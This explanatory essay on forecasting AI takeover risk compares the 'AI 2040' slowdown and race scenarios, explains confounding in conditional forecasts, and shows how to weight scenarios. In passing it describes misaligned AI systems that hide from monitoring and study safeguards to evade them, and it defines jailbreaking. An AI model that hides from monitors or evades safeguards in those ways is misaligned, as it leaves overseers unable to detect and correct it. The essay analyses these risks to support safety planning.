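Tom Davidson argues that a failed deal could be worse than no deal. Plan A limits what developers do with chips but lets the world keep building them. If the agreement collapsed, this accumulated computing power, which Davidson calls "dry tinder", would be available for a race, and AI systems could improve much faster than if the countries had never slowed down.

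In his example, which *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes, the default is fairly safe. Without a deal, a shortage of computing power would prevent AI systems from rapidly improving their own software, and the risk of extinction would be 10%. A deal that removed the shortage and then failed could cause the rapid self-improvement it was meant to prevent.

The reviewer replies that speed may not be a major cause of the risk. How much people know about alignment when the explosion begins could matter more, and they would keep learning while the deal lasted. The explosion also might not happen at full speed, because people and AI systems would both have some influence over it. The reviewer concludes that the danger of letting computing power grow is very uncertain.

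Lifland's figures are compatible with either view. If the deal collapsed after three years in which computing power quadrupled each year, the limit Plan A sets for growth in chip production, the world would have 64 times as much computing power. By the rule of thumb Kokotajlo gave Lawfare, research would then be about eight times as fast, so a takeoff that would have lasted a year would take six or seven weeks.

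If takeoff length explains the whole difference between Plans A and D, each halving of that length divides the odds of avoiding takeover by 2.2. Three halvings would reduce the chance of avoiding takeover from Plan D's 25% to about 3%. But if researcher-years explain the whole difference, and researchers have done half of Plan A's work by the time the deal collapses, the chance would be about 69%. These are extreme cases, and they ignore any advances in AI during the deal. Davidson emphasises the speed of a takeoff, and the reviewer emphasises what people have learned before it starts. Their dispute is hard to settle because Plan A increases both the time and the research.

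#### How durable the deal has to be

A forecaster can still work out how likely the deal must be to hold. Suppose that the chance of avoiding takeover is 85% if the deal lasts long enough. The table shows three possibilities for what happens if it doesn't:

| Chance of avoiding takeover after a collapse | Overall chance if 80% of deals hold | Overall chance if 50% hold | Share that must hold to match Plan D | Share that must hold to match Plan C |
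|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, worse than an ordinary race | 70% | 48% | 20% | 40% |
| 25%, the same as Plan D | 73% | 55% | Any | 25% |
| 45%, because people have learned a lot | 77% | 65% | Any | Any |

If 80% of deals hold, even a very dangerous collapse changes the overall figure by only a few percentage points. The middle row is close to Lifland's 72%, which should already allow for some failures, since it assumes only that countries attempt the plan. The objection matters much more if deals are as likely to fail as to hold.

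It also matters more to people who think the default is safe. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of avoiding takeover at 90% without a deal, 97% if a deal holds and 60% if it collapses. The deal must then have at least an 81% chance of holding to be worthwhile:

(0.90 − 0.60) / (0.97 − 0.60) ≈ 0.81.

Someone who accepts Lifland's 75% risk under Plan D has much less to lose from a failed attempt at Plan A. Davidson's view of Plan A may therefore differ from the scenario's partly because they differ on what happens without it.

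#### Destroying the tinder

The authors' main answer is that the US and China could destroy each other's computing power if the deal failed. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029 and 60 billion in 2034. To return to the 2029 level, countries would have to destroy 99.7% of that computing power.

Under Plan A, the US gets 35% of the world's computing power, China 20% and other countries 45%. If the two powers destroyed only their own combined 55%, the remaining 27 billion H100-equivalents would still be 135 times the 2029 total. The destruction would therefore have to extend to other countries. The project's September summary for policymakers recommends self-destruct switches on data centres, which could help if every country installed them and nobody disabled them. After the destruction, a large robot workforce could quickly rebuild chip factories.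 *Plan A by AI 2040* notes that the plan's limit on robots would slow the rebuilding, but questions how reliably countries could destroy the robots.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement suggested that countries start the deal by destroying many existing chips, the factories that make them and the specialised machines those factories need. The commenter estimated that if the deal later failed, rebuilding the industry and training cutting-edge systems again would take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to negotiate another agreement.

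One person replied that this was plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but that secret projects were a danger. A hidden group with 100,000 chips would have little advantage in a world full of data centres, but could have a large one in a world with almost none. The original commenter thought spies would have an over 70% chance of discovering such a project, and that other countries would then probably bomb it. Someone else objected that the world would gain much less from a pause if AI systems hardly improved during it and did little useful work. This is the same trade-off in another form, since Plan A relies on the computing power that makes a collapse dangerous for much of its safety research.

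The danger from a collapse would change over the life of the deal. At first there would be little extra computing power, but also few new ways to enforce the agreement. *Plan A by AI 2040* expects AI systems to become better at enforcement over time, and reliable lie detectors could eventually make it hard for leaders to hide cheating. But in the scenario, those detectors don't arrive until 2037, three years after computing power has reached 300 times its 2029 level. A collapse in the mid-2030s would therefore happen when the stock of chips was enormous but one of the best safeguards against cheating didn't yet exist.

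## Telling a correlation with carefulness from an effect of it

In Lifland's table, the risk of takeover is 75% under Plan D and 28% under Plan A. Switching from D to A would remove 47 points of risk only if the plan itself causes the whole gap. A world that attempts Plan A probably differs from a racing world in other ways. Its leaders may be wiser, which would make the plan look better than it is, or its AI systems may have frightened everyone into cooperating, which would make the plan look worse.

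Statisticians distinguish conditioning on an event from intervening to bring it about. A forecaster who conditions on coordination imagines learning that it happened and revises her beliefs about what might have led to it. If she imagines an intervention instead, she keeps her beliefs about the past unchanged, adds coordination and works out the consequences.

### When alarm leads to coordination

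The two methods can give very different answers. Suppose a forecaster thinks alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, AI systems keep misbehaving in alarming ways, so countries are much more likely to coordinate.

| | Alignment is hard | Alignment is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that countries coordinate | 40% | 5% |
| Risk without coordination | 80% | 20% |
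| Risk with coordination | 50% | 5% |

Coordination helps in both cases, by 30 points if alignment is hard and by 15 if it is easy. To see what an observer would find, we can split the future into four kinds of world:

| World | Probability | Risk | Contribution to overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, with coordination | 20% | 50% | 10 points |
| Easy, with coordination | 2.5% | 5% | 0.1 points |
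| Hard, without coordination | 30% | 80% | 24 points |
| Easy, without coordination | 47.5% | 20% | 9.5 points |

Countries coordinate in 22.5% of all worlds, and the risk in those worlds is 10.1 / 22.5, or 45%. In the other 77.5%, the risk is 33.5 / 77.5, or 43%. Coordination lowers the risk whether alignment is hard or easy, but it appears to raise the risk slightly overall because alignment is hard in 89% of the worlds with coordination and only 39% of the worlds without it.

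Imposing coordination everywhere would leave alignment as hard as it was before, so the forecaster should keep the original 50% for each case:

- Risk if every world coordinates: 0.50 × 50% + 0.50 × 5% = 27.5%
- Risk if no world coordinates: 0.50 × 80% + 0.50 × 20% = 50%

Coordination therefore cuts the risk by 22.5 percentage points. Overall risk on the present course is 43.6%, and imposing coordination everywhere would reduce that by only about 16 points, because some countries would have coordinated anyway.

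In practice, nobody can impose coordination everywhere. A diplomatic effort might make it ten percentage points more likely, whether alignment is hard or easy. That would lower the overall risk by a tenth of 22.5 points, or about 2.3 points. Someone who relied on the observed risks of 45% with coordination and 43% without it would expect the same effort to raise the risk by about 0.2 points.

The observed figures are still the right ones for calculating the overall risk. Weighting them by 22.5% and 77.5% gives the correct 43.6%, whereas applying the same weights to 27.5% and 50% would give 44.9%. A forecaster who wants to estimate the overall risk and advise governments needs both sets of estimates.

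A real event can both change the risk from AI and give evidence of how large that risk already was. Convergence Analysis notes that an AI accident might act as a "warning shot" and improve society's response. The same accident might also show that AI systems are harder to control than people thought. In late July 2026, as Hamamoto notes, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. The letter may make a deal more likely, but a forecaster who counts it as good news should also consider what worried the signers.

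### When competence leads to both care and safety

The opposite bias arises if capable institutions are better both at being careful and at everything else that prevents a catastrophe. Suppose that half of all worlds have competent governments and companies. These worlds coordinate 40% of the time, and the others 5% of the time, as before. This time coordination achieves little:

| | Competent institutions | Less competent institutions |
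|---|---|---|
| Risk without coordination | 30% | 60% |
| Risk with coordination | 25% | 55% |

The observed risk is 28% with coordination and 48% without it. An observer would conclude that coordination lowers the risk by about 20 percentage points, four times its real effect of 5. Most of the gap exists because 89% of the worlds that coordinate have competent institutions, which would have kept the risk fairly low anyway. Even 5 points may overstate the effect in worlds with less competent institutions, since a government that would never have chosen coordination might run it badly.

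Both biases could affect the same estimate, and they may not cancel out. Alarm probably matters more for a deal between rival countries, which have strong reasons to keep racing until something scares them. Competence probably matters more when one company slows down voluntarily, because that depends on who runs the company. The gap in risk between Plans C and D, for example, includes the benefit of a more responsible company as well as the benefit of slowing down.

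### The same problem in prediction markets

The closest published debate is about prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as probabilities. A conditional market refunds all bets if its condition isn't met. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed that governments use conditional markets to choose policies, an idea he calls futarchy. An early objection, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, argues that the prices can't guide someone choosing actions by their effects.

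The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight (2022), in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, illustrated the objection with a real market, which used points instead of money. The market gave an 18% chance of a nuclear launch in combat that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine. Together with two related markets, this implied a 5.4% chance if NATO did not. The obvious explanation is that a no-fly zone would lead to clashes between NATO and Russian aircraft, and then to escalation. Another is that the declaration might show that NATO's leaders were aggressive and likely to take other risks that could end in nuclear war. The prices would fit either explanation. Dynomight's later post, *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, reduces the point to the difference between observing something and doing it.

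In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson accepts that the correlation and the effect can differ, but only when the people making the decision use information that isn't in the prices. He gives a worst-case example in which a market favours keeping a chief executive although the speculators' best information favours dismissal. In most of the other cases he tried, the bias didn't reverse the market's advice.

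An experiment with two coins shows how the bias arises. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands on the same side, and there is a 59% chance that this side is heads. Traders can buy a contract on each coin that pays $1 for heads. A day before trading closes, the organiser reveals which side coin B always lands on. The organiser then flips the coin whose contract has the higher price and refunds everyone who bet on the other.

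On the information available at the start, coin A is slightly better than coin B. But traders know that B will be flipped only if it turns out to always land heads. Otherwise, its price will collapse and they will get their money back. A contract on B is therefore worth nearly $1 before the announcement. When Bolton Bailey ran the experiment, traders bid B far above A.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson replies that this happens only when new information arrives after the market sets prices but before the decision. He recommends holding the market just before the decision and letting people with inside information trade. If the time of the decision is uncertain, each market can include "wait and decide later" as an option.

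This reply works less well for most estimates of AI risk, because they follow the sequence Hanson warns against. For example, a forecaster in 2026 estimates the risk if the US and China make a deal in 2029. Before then, governments will learn more about how hard alignment is, and what they learn will affect whether they make the deal. Hanson would advise asking again in 2029, just before the decision. That would help a president facing the choice, but not anyone who has to decide in 2026 whether to start preparing for a deal.

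Randomising the decision would remove the bias, because the result of a coin toss doesn't depend on alignment or leaders' competence. Hanson suggests rejecting a random 5% of the proposals that a market would otherwise have approved. Nobody is likely to decide a treaty on superintelligence this way, but a regulator could randomise small, repeated decisions, such as which new models spend an extra month in testing. It could then measure how many more faults the extra month reveals, though it would still have to judge how those faults relate to takeover.

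When a very close election settles a large decision, the outcome is more like a coin toss, and Hanson has suggested prediction markets whose bets count only if the vote is almost even. Forecasters could estimate takeover risk if a candidate who favours a deal with China narrowly wins the 2028 US presidential election, and again if that candidate narrowly loses. The candidate's other policies would still affect the estimates, and Dynomight notes that a disputed result could itself cause trouble.

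### Wording a question so that it asks about the effect

A natural way to ask about a slowdown is:

> If the US and China attempt a verified slowdown in 2029, what is the probability of a misaligned takeover by 2050?

Two forecasters with identical beliefs could answer this differently. One might infer that something alarming must have happened by 2029, while the other might leave her view of alignment unchanged. A better version, also invented, says what to hold fixed:

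> Imagine the world as you expect it to be on 1 March 2029. On that day, the US and China begin to attempt a verified slowdown, for reasons that give you no new evidence about how hard alignment is or how competent their leaders are. What is the probability of a misaligned takeover by 2050? What would it be if, in the same world, they did not make the attempt?

The second half matters because the effect is the difference between the two answers. The wording also leaves open everything that happens after 1 March. Fixing how much people knew about alignment in 2035 would exclude one of the main benefits of slowing down. Dynomight warns more generally that an analysis should control for the common causes of an action and its outcome, but never for the action's consequences.

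The imagined situation may be too strange to judge. As with the "no effort" condition, some changes can't happen without changing much else, and governments that saw no new danger might never attempt a slowdown. The question can instead specify a modest cause for the slowdown, such as a narrow election result or a president's personal interest in arms control.

Alternatively, the forecaster can estimate the risk separately for worlds where alignment is hard and easy, with and without the slowdown, as in the first example. She then averages the results using the probability she gives to each difficulty before anyone acts. Adding competence as a second common cause would require eight risk estimates instead of four. This makes her reasoning visible, but it works only if she has thought of all the important common causes. A quick test for any existing estimate is to ask the person who made it,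 "If you learned that this scenario had happened, would you change your mind about how hard alignment is?" If so, the estimate may partly reflect what the scenario reveals about alignment's difficulty, as well as any effect of the scenario itself.

*AI 2040*'s comparison covers attempts that begin in early 2029. The outcome comes later, so it can't have caused the attempt. But the wording, as Hamamoto reports it, doesn't include the US's reason for making the attempt, so a hidden factor could still have caused both the attempt and the outcome.

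The authors seem to have an effect in mind. According to Hamamoto, they treat carrying out Plan A as their recommendation and the events that follow as their predictions, which is how someone would describe an intervention and its consequences. But in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, they concede that they wish they had better separated description from recommendation. They wrote a supplement on Plan A's assumptions partly for this reason. The ambiguity matters most for Plan A because the authors consider it unlikely. They would learn more about the world from an unlikely plan going ahead than from companies racing as expected.

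#### Building the causes into a model

Some researchers set out the causes in a diagram or a mathematical model instead of relying on the wording of a question. Convergence Analysis describes two approaches with different purposes. Kilian and colleagues surveyed experts about 14 features of the future and used a computer to reduce millions of combinations to four scenarios. These matched clusters of the experts' forecasts, which show which features the experts expect to occur together. Clarke and colleagues mapped how 26 features influence one another and the chance of an existential catastrophe, so a user can change one feature and follow the effects through the map. Convergence Analysis warns that such a map is fragile because it is hard to get every link right for an unprecedented process.

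The map also has to match what its user can change. Nobody can choose how hard alignment is, but Convergence Analysis notes that some facts that are fixed for one actor may be changeable by another. A president can propose a treaty, for example, while a company may have to treat China's behaviour as given.

EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* models people and cooperative AI systems that produce more cooperative AI labour but accidentally produce some uncooperative labour too. They also develop monitoring technology, while the uncooperative systems reproduce and get better at hiding. With business as usual, about 25% of AI labour ends up uncooperative on the model's central path, and small changes can lead to a full takeover. A user can improve monitoring and rerun the model with every other setting unchanged, so any difference in the outcome is, by construction, an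 effect of monitoring rather than a correlation with it. The size of that effect still depends on several parameters that EleutherAI describes as highly uncertain.

### A panel that estimated the effect of named safeguards

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) came closer than most AI forecasts to separating a danger from the response to it. The institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, 59% of whom had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory work, and 22 top generalist forecasters. It asked them for the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then asked how that probability would change in thirteen scenarios about the abilities of large language models (the systems behind AI chatbots), and with specific safeguards.

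| Condition | Median expert's estimate of the annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, but safeguards are in place | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, AI companies would keep their most capable models private and protect them against "jailbreaking", or tricking a model into ignoring its rules. Major economies would also require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders.

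The 0.4% has to be compared with 1.25%, because both estimates assume that AI can help non-experts make influenza. The safeguards then remove 0.85 percentage points, or about two-thirds of the risk, and undo nearly nine-tenths of the increase from the baseline. Comparing 0.4% with the more widely quoted 1.5% would mix two different dangers. (Even the correct comparison is approximate, since the median answers to two questions may come from different experts.)

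The institute fixed what AI could do before introducing the safeguards, which largely prevented participants from treating the safeguards as a sign of greater danger. Participants' assumptions about competence could still bias their answers. For example, a participant told that major economies had passed screening laws might picture governments that were also better at detecting and containing outbreaks.

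The increase from 0.3% to 1.5% is different because a high test score is a sign of epidemic risk rather than a cause of it. The score suggests that a model can help with laboratory work, and probably that it has other dangerous abilities too. Readers who see the score want to know what to believe, so they need the conditional estimate. Most participants didn't expect that score until after 2030, but by April 2025 OpenAI's o3 model had already matched a top team of virologists. Unless the score's early arrival changed how participants interpreted the test, their own figures implied a risk in 2028 much closer to 1.5% than to 0.3%.

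The Forecasting Research Institute's later work makes the same distinction in its wording. In 2025, a company called Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether access to language models improved people's laboratory skills. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a major outbreak after seeing the results. They also predicted that a fivefold improvement in a future trial would be "associated with" a doubling of the risk, meaning that the result would reveal a danger that already existed.

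Forecasters could copy several features of this research when estimating takeover risk. The institute specified the event, the year, the danger and the safeguards, and asked both specialists and generalists. The trial then tested one step on the path to an epidemic, and respondents' estimates converged after they saw the results and one another's forecasts. Researchers could similarly test whether monitoring catches a model trained to misbehave, and ask a panel to revise its estimates of takeover risk.

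The size of the reduction doesn't apply to AI takeover. Someone who wants to cause an epidemic needs physical materials, so screening can block a necessary step even if AI provides all the knowledge. A misaligned system might study the safeguards and look for ways around them. Biologists also have experience of real outbreaks, while nobody has observed an AI takeover. A law on DNA orders leaves AI's abilities largely unchanged, so the panel could treat its safeguards as an addition to an otherwise fixed world. That is much harder to do with Plan A, because a slowdown changes when dangerous systems arrive, how much computing power exists by then and how much people have learned.

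A takeover question could still follow the order of the institute's questions. For example, forecasters could assume that AI systems can do all the work of AI research, and that tests have caught one in ten of them deceiving their developers. They would then estimate the risk of takeover if companies continue at full speed, and again if governments require a six-month pause. Because the alarming evidence is the same in both cases, forecasters can't take the pause as a sign that alignment is harder than expected.

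## Weighting the scenarios and using the result

An overall estimate needs a weight for each scenario as well as a conditional risk. Five of *AI 2040*'s six authors gave weights for the plans in Lifland's comparison, and Hamamoto reports the ranges:

| Plan | Weights across five authors |
|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage of China | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | 8–25% |
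| C: burning the lead | 10–20% |
| D: race | 25–50% |

All five consider Plan D the most likely. Larsen gives it 50%, Kokotajlo and Dean 30% each, Greenblatt 28% and Lifland 25%. Larsen told Axios in July that the world was on track for a "really scary status quo". Plan A has the lowest range of estimates, although the AI Futures Project considers it "plausible enough to aim for".

A forecaster who borrows these weights should take them all from one author, because the ranges don't form a consistent set. Their lower ends add up to 54% and their upper ends to 125%. Each author's figure for Plan D still limits the weight left for the residual scenario, which includes Plan S (the authors count it under "Other"). The lowest weights that anyone gave the other four plans add up to 29%. Larsen has 50% left after Plan D, so his residual scenario can get at most 21%. Lifland has 75% left, which allows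 at most 46%.

### Matching the weights to the risks

According to Hamamoto, the weights are the odds that each plan happens, whereas Lifland's risks assume only that the US attempts it. A forecaster therefore has to multiply Lifland's 72% chance of avoiding takeover under Plan A by the probability that the US attempts the plan. A forecaster who counts only deals that last needs a figure higher than 72% and a separate row for failed attempts.

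80,000 Hours reports a range of 5–20% for Plan A "or something like it". That looser wording may explain why the range is higher than 3–15%. It also covers deals weaker than the one Lifland assessed, so the 72% may not apply to all of them.

Dates can cause a similar mismatch. Lifland's risk estimates apply to plans that begin in early 2029, but Kokotajlo sees an even chance that AI systems will have fully automated AI research by then. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts slightly and judged that AI was advancing 70–90% as fast as its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, had predicted. A forecaster who agrees with Kokotajlo could count the futures with early automation under Plan D, but she should then probably raise that plan's risk too. She could instead put them in the residual, which may then become the largest scenario.

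### How far news should move the weights

A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to revise the weights after news. The forecaster multiplies each scenario's weight by the probability of the news in that scenario, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose Plan C has a weight of 15% and Plan D 25%, and a company does something twice as likely under C as under D. The ratio of C's weight to D's changes from 15:25 to 30:25. News that is equally likely under both, however dramatic, leaves the ratio unchanged.

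On Lawfare's podcast in August, the host said that Kokotajlo had raised his probability for Plan A from 15% to 18% and lowered his probability for Plan D from 30% to 20% after the Hugging Face incident, and Kokotajlo did not dispute the figures. The ratio of A to D rose from 0.5 to 0.9, so he was in effect treating the news as 1.8 times as likely under Plan A as under Plan D. The other seven points must have gone to the remaining plans or to the residual.

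Both of his new figures fall outside the ranges Hamamoto reports, which suggests the published comparison still uses his earlier views. With the new figures, the ranges would be 3–18% for Plan A and 20–50% for Plan D.

Anyone who starts from the authors' July weights should adjust them only for what has happened since. The evidence below runs to early October 2026. Its assigned strengths are rough judgments, and another forecaster could reasonably choose different ones.

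#### Lead time

Kokotajlo told Lawfare that US companies were about six months ahead of China. That is long enough for Plans C and C+, but far too short for anything like Plan A's extra five years unless China also slows down. A six-month lead does little to distinguish C, C+ and D, because the US can spend no more than a few months in any of them.

If the US lead changed, it would be hard to tell how to adjust the weights. If the lead shrank to one month, the US would have less time for safety work, which favours Plan D, but it would also have less hope of winning a race, which might favour a deal. If the lead grew to eighteen months, a pause would become easier, but a deal would look less necessary to American officials.

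The lead over domestic rivals matters more for separating C from C+, since a company with a short lead can't pause for long voluntarily, but the government could still impose a long pause on every company. The company with the best public model changes often, which suggests that domestic leads are short. This is modest evidence for D over C, but it barely affects the likelihood of C+.

Public releases are a poor measure of lead time, however, because companies finish models well before they release them. Suppose one company releases a model in March and a rival releases an equally good one in June, so the lead appears to be three months. If the first company finished its model in January and the rival finished in May, the real lead was four months. If the rival instead finished in February and spent four months testing, the lead was only one month. A company may also keep its best model for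 its own research, in which case the public ranking omits the system that matters most for automating AI development.

#### Developers' willingness to slow down

According to Kokotajlo, OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed the July employees' letter on pacing AI development. He told Lawfare that until recently the companies had basically said they would race, and he took their response to the letter to mean "How about not plan D?" In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

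These statements are stronger evidence for Plans A and C+ than for Plan C. A company can sincerely want a rule that binds all its rivals and still race until the rule takes effect. Making such statements also requires little of a company, so it would be reasonable to treat them as perhaps 1.3 times as likely under A or C+ as under D.

OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their training during 2026. A pause slows a company's progress, so it is better evidence than a statement. But a company in Plan D might also pause after an incident to repair its systems. A pause would strongly favour Plan C if it lasted more than a month, covered the most capable models and continued after the company had fixed the immediate fault. Without those features, treating a pause as 1.5 times as likely under Plan C as under Plan D seems generous.

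In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause. This is evidence for Plan D, because a company that expected to spend its lead on safety would have had less reason to remove the pledge. The evidence is weak, though, because a company can pause without having promised to, as Anthropic later did. The scenario weights published in July may also already reflect the removal, so a forecaster who starts from them shouldn't count it again.

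#### Government involvement

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary and sets no penalties and no limit on speed. *AI 2040*'s story for Plan D opens with a president who promises "light-touch AI regulation", and the accord fits that description well. The accord is therefore evidence for D over C+, by a factor of perhaps 1.2. The factor is small because governments often try voluntary measures before they legislate, so the accord could also be an early step towards C+.

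A legal limit on research computing would be much stronger evidence. Hamamoto reports that Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September, citing estimates that leading companies spend about half their computing power on AI research and development. He suggested cutting the share to something like 10%. By his rule of thumb, research with a tenth of the computing power goes about a third as fast. Cutting the share from half to 10% would leave research with a fifth of its computing power, so it would go slightly less than half as fast, and a one-year takeoff would last a little over two years. A 20% limit, an example that 80,000 Hours includes among his proposals, would stretch the same takeoff to about a year and a half, which is as long as Lifland expects it to last under Plan C+.

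If Congress passed either limit, the US would be in Plan C+ almost by definition. The testimony itself is weak evidence, since witnesses often propose laws that never pass.

Domestic rules might also make Plan A more likely. Kokotajlo now thinks China would be more willing to join a deal if the US had already begun to regulate its own companies. He adds that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so a slowdown in the US would also slow China. If he is right, a forecaster who gives C+ more weight after a new law should also give Plan A more weight.

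#### International coordination

The US–China dialogue on AI may be only weak evidence for Plan A, because the two countries also negotiate in *AI 2040*'s stories for Plans B, C and D. Talks alone might be only 1.1 or 1.2 times as likely under A as under D. An American offer to admit Chinese inspectors, even to a single data centre, could easily be five times as likely under A as under D, because the US refuses to make such an offer in the stories for B, C and D.

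One reason to take the dialogue more seriously is that Plan A may not begin with a treaty. Kokotajlo compares the plan to cooperation between the US and the Soviet Union during the Second World War. Their staffs planned together continually, although the two countries had been close to enemies before and the Soviets were spying on the American atomic bomb project. He imagines hundreds of officials in each government in constant contact. A forecaster could track how often officials meet and whether they bring engineers who work on verification, to see whether the dialogue is developing this way.

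Coordination could also mean a halt. A commenter in the forum discussion *What's the plan for Plan A legislation* thought that recent political momentum pointed much more towards Plan S than Plan A. Kokotajlo also expects large parts of the public to support shutting AI development down. The published weights include this possibility under "Other", which has no risk estimate. A forecaster who takes it seriously should give Plan S its own row, so that news making a halt more likely doesn't just add weight to "Other".

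#### Safety staff and computing power

Plan D's 200 researcher-years of safety work, spread over about a year, amount to 200 people working full time. A count of a few hundred safety researchers across the leading companies would therefore roughly match Plan D. That count would be only weak evidence against Plan A, because most of Plan A's researchers would start work after the deal.

A safety share below 1% would put a company in Plan E instead of Plan D, but the forecaster has to check what the percentage refers to. If a company spends half its computing power on research and 1.5% of that half on safety, its safety share is above the threshold as a percentage of research computing power but below it, at 0.75%, as a percentage of the total.

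#### Counting the same news twice

The Hugging Face incident may have contributed to the employees' letter, the companies' statements and some of the pauses, so these events may not be independent. If a forecaster treated four such events as independent, and each as 1.5 times as likely under Plan C as under Plan D, the ratio of C to D would rise from 15:25 to 76:25. That would make Plan C about three times as likely as Plan D, largely because of one incident. It is safer to estimate how likely the whole sequence was under each plan and revise the weights once.

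### The combined estimate

The weights below are illustrative, but each lies within the authors' range. The table combines them with Lifland's chances of avoiding takeover:

| Scenario | Weight | Chance of avoiding takeover | Points towards avoiding takeover | Points towards takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | 72% | 5.76 | 2.24 |
| B | 10% | 50% | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| C+ | 15% | 45% | 6.75 | 8.25 |
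| C | 15% | 40% | 6.00 | 9.00 |
| D | 25% | 25% | 6.25 | 18.75 |
| All named plans | 73% | | 29.76 | 43.24 |
| Residual | 27% | Not estimated | 0–27 | 0–27 |

The overall chance of avoiding takeover is therefore between 29.8% and 56.8%. The residual scenario accounts for the entire range. A forecaster who reported only the average of the named plans, about 41%, would be implicitly assuming that the residual scenario is as dangerous as the named plans are on average.

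Splitting the residual into parts gives a more useful answer. These figures are invented:

| Part of the residual | Weight | Chance of avoiding takeover | Points towards avoiding takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan S | 7% | 70% | 4.9 |
| AI progress stalls for decades | 8% | 95% | 7.6 |
| AI automates AI research before 2029 | 7% | 20% | 1.4 |
| Anything else | 5% | 40% | 2.0 |

The residual now adds 15.9 points, which makes the overall chance about 46%. If the forecaster moved five points of weight from stalled progress to early automation, the overall chance would fall to about 42%. Her view of how fast AI will advance can therefore matter as much as her view of what governments will do.

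A single author's weights can sometimes support a firm conclusion even when some of them are missing. If Larsen's 50% for Plan D is combined with Lifland's risks, the chance of avoiding takeover is between 26% and 47% whatever the missing weights are, so takeover is more likely than not.

Mixing authors' estimates in this way is useful as a test, but it can also hide what they disagree about. Kokotajlo's original weight for Plan D (30%) was close to Greenblatt's (28%), but Kokotajlo puts the risk of takeover under Plan D at 90%, while Greenblatt puts it at 45%. Plan D therefore adds 27 percentage points to Kokotajlo's overall risk estimate and about 13 to Greenblatt's.

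An author's scenario weights and risk estimates may also depend on the same belief, such as how fast takeoff will be. Kokotajlo points out that if a shortage of computing power would make takeoff slow, governments should find AI easier to control, because small secret projects would fall far behind. If takeoff could be very fast, secret projects would be more dangerous, and so would the large data centres that already exist. Someone who expects a slow takeoff may therefore give more weight to a deal and also estimate a lower risk under every plan. Combining that person's weights with the risk estimates of someone who expects a fast takeoff would mix incompatible assumptions, and the result would match neither person's view.

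#### What good news does to the total

Suppose a forecaster judges that everything since July, taken together, is 1.5 times as likely under Plans A, C+ and C as in any other future. Plan D's weight then falls from 25% to 21%, Plan A's rises from 8% to 10%, and C and C+ rise from 15% to 19% each. The average chance of avoiding takeover across the named plans rises only from 40.8% to 42.4%, because most of the shifted weight goes to C and C+, which Lifland also considers dangerous.

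Some of the same news, such as the Hugging Face incident, may also be a reason to revise the risk estimates. If the forecaster lowered the chance of avoiding takeover by two percentage points under every plan, she would end up slightly more worried than before.

### Changing the scenario or improving it

The combined estimate can help people to compare two kinds of work. One kind, such as promoting an agreement, makes a safer scenario more likely. The other, such as finding better ways to detect deception, improves the chances within a scenario. With Lifland's figures:

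- Moving five points of weight from Plan D to Plan A adds 5 × (0.72 − 0.25) = 2.35 points to the overall chance of avoiding takeover.
- Moving five points from Plan D to Plan C adds 5 × (0.40 − 0.25) = 0.75 points.
- Raising the chance of avoiding takeover under Plan D by five points adds 1.25 points if Plan D has a weight of 25%, and 2.5 points if it has a weight of 50%.

An advocate for Plan A would therefore do more good than a researcher who helps only under Plan D, unless Plan D is very likely. But the comparison changes with the author:

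| | Moving five points from D to A | Raising the chance within D by five points |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2.35 | 1.25 |
| Kokotajlo | 3.0–3.6 | 1.5 |
| Greenblatt | 0.75–1.3 | 1.4 |

Kokotajlo's figures strongly favour working on the deal. Greenblatt's slightly favour preparing for the race, because he thinks hurried developers have a 55% chance of avoiding takeover anyway. (The table uses Kokotajlo's original weight for Plan D. His revised weight of 20% would reduce the 1.5 to 1.0.)

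Five points may not be equally hard to gain in each case. Raising the chance under Plan D from 10% to 15%, as Kokotajlo's figures would require, multiplies the odds by 1.6, while raising it from 55% to 60%, as Greenblatt's would require, multiplies them by only 1.2. Five extra points for Plan A would nearly triple its weight for an author who starts at 3%, but would increase a weight of 15% by only a third. A fair comparison has to estimate what a given amount of money or staff could achieve, and none of these figures include that.

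The gain also depends on which plan loses the weight. If a campaign for Plan A mainly wins over people who would otherwise have supported domestic regulation, the five points come from C+, and the move adds 1.35 points instead of 2.35. If it wins over supporters of Plan S, and Plan S is about as safe as Plan A, the move adds almost nothing. The calculation also assumes that the plans themselves cause the differences between the estimates. If only half of the 47-point gap between A and D comes from the plan itself, moving five points from D to A adds about 1.2 points, slightly less than the improvement within Plan D.

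Some work helps in several futures. A better test for deception might raise the chance of avoiding takeover by five points under every named plan, which would add 0.73 × 5 = 3.65 points. That is more than either kind of work in Lifland's row. A more specialised improvement can be valuable to those carrying out a plan and still add little to the total today. Tom Davidson suggests a version of Plan A that limits chips and allows more progress in software, so that a failed deal would leave less computing power for a race. Kokotajlo calls this reasonable but prefers his own version, because nobody can uninvent an algorithm and because safer AI designs may need much more computing power. If Davidson's version were safer by ten points, choosing it would add 0.8 points at a weight of 8%. It could add more if governments found that version easier to accept.

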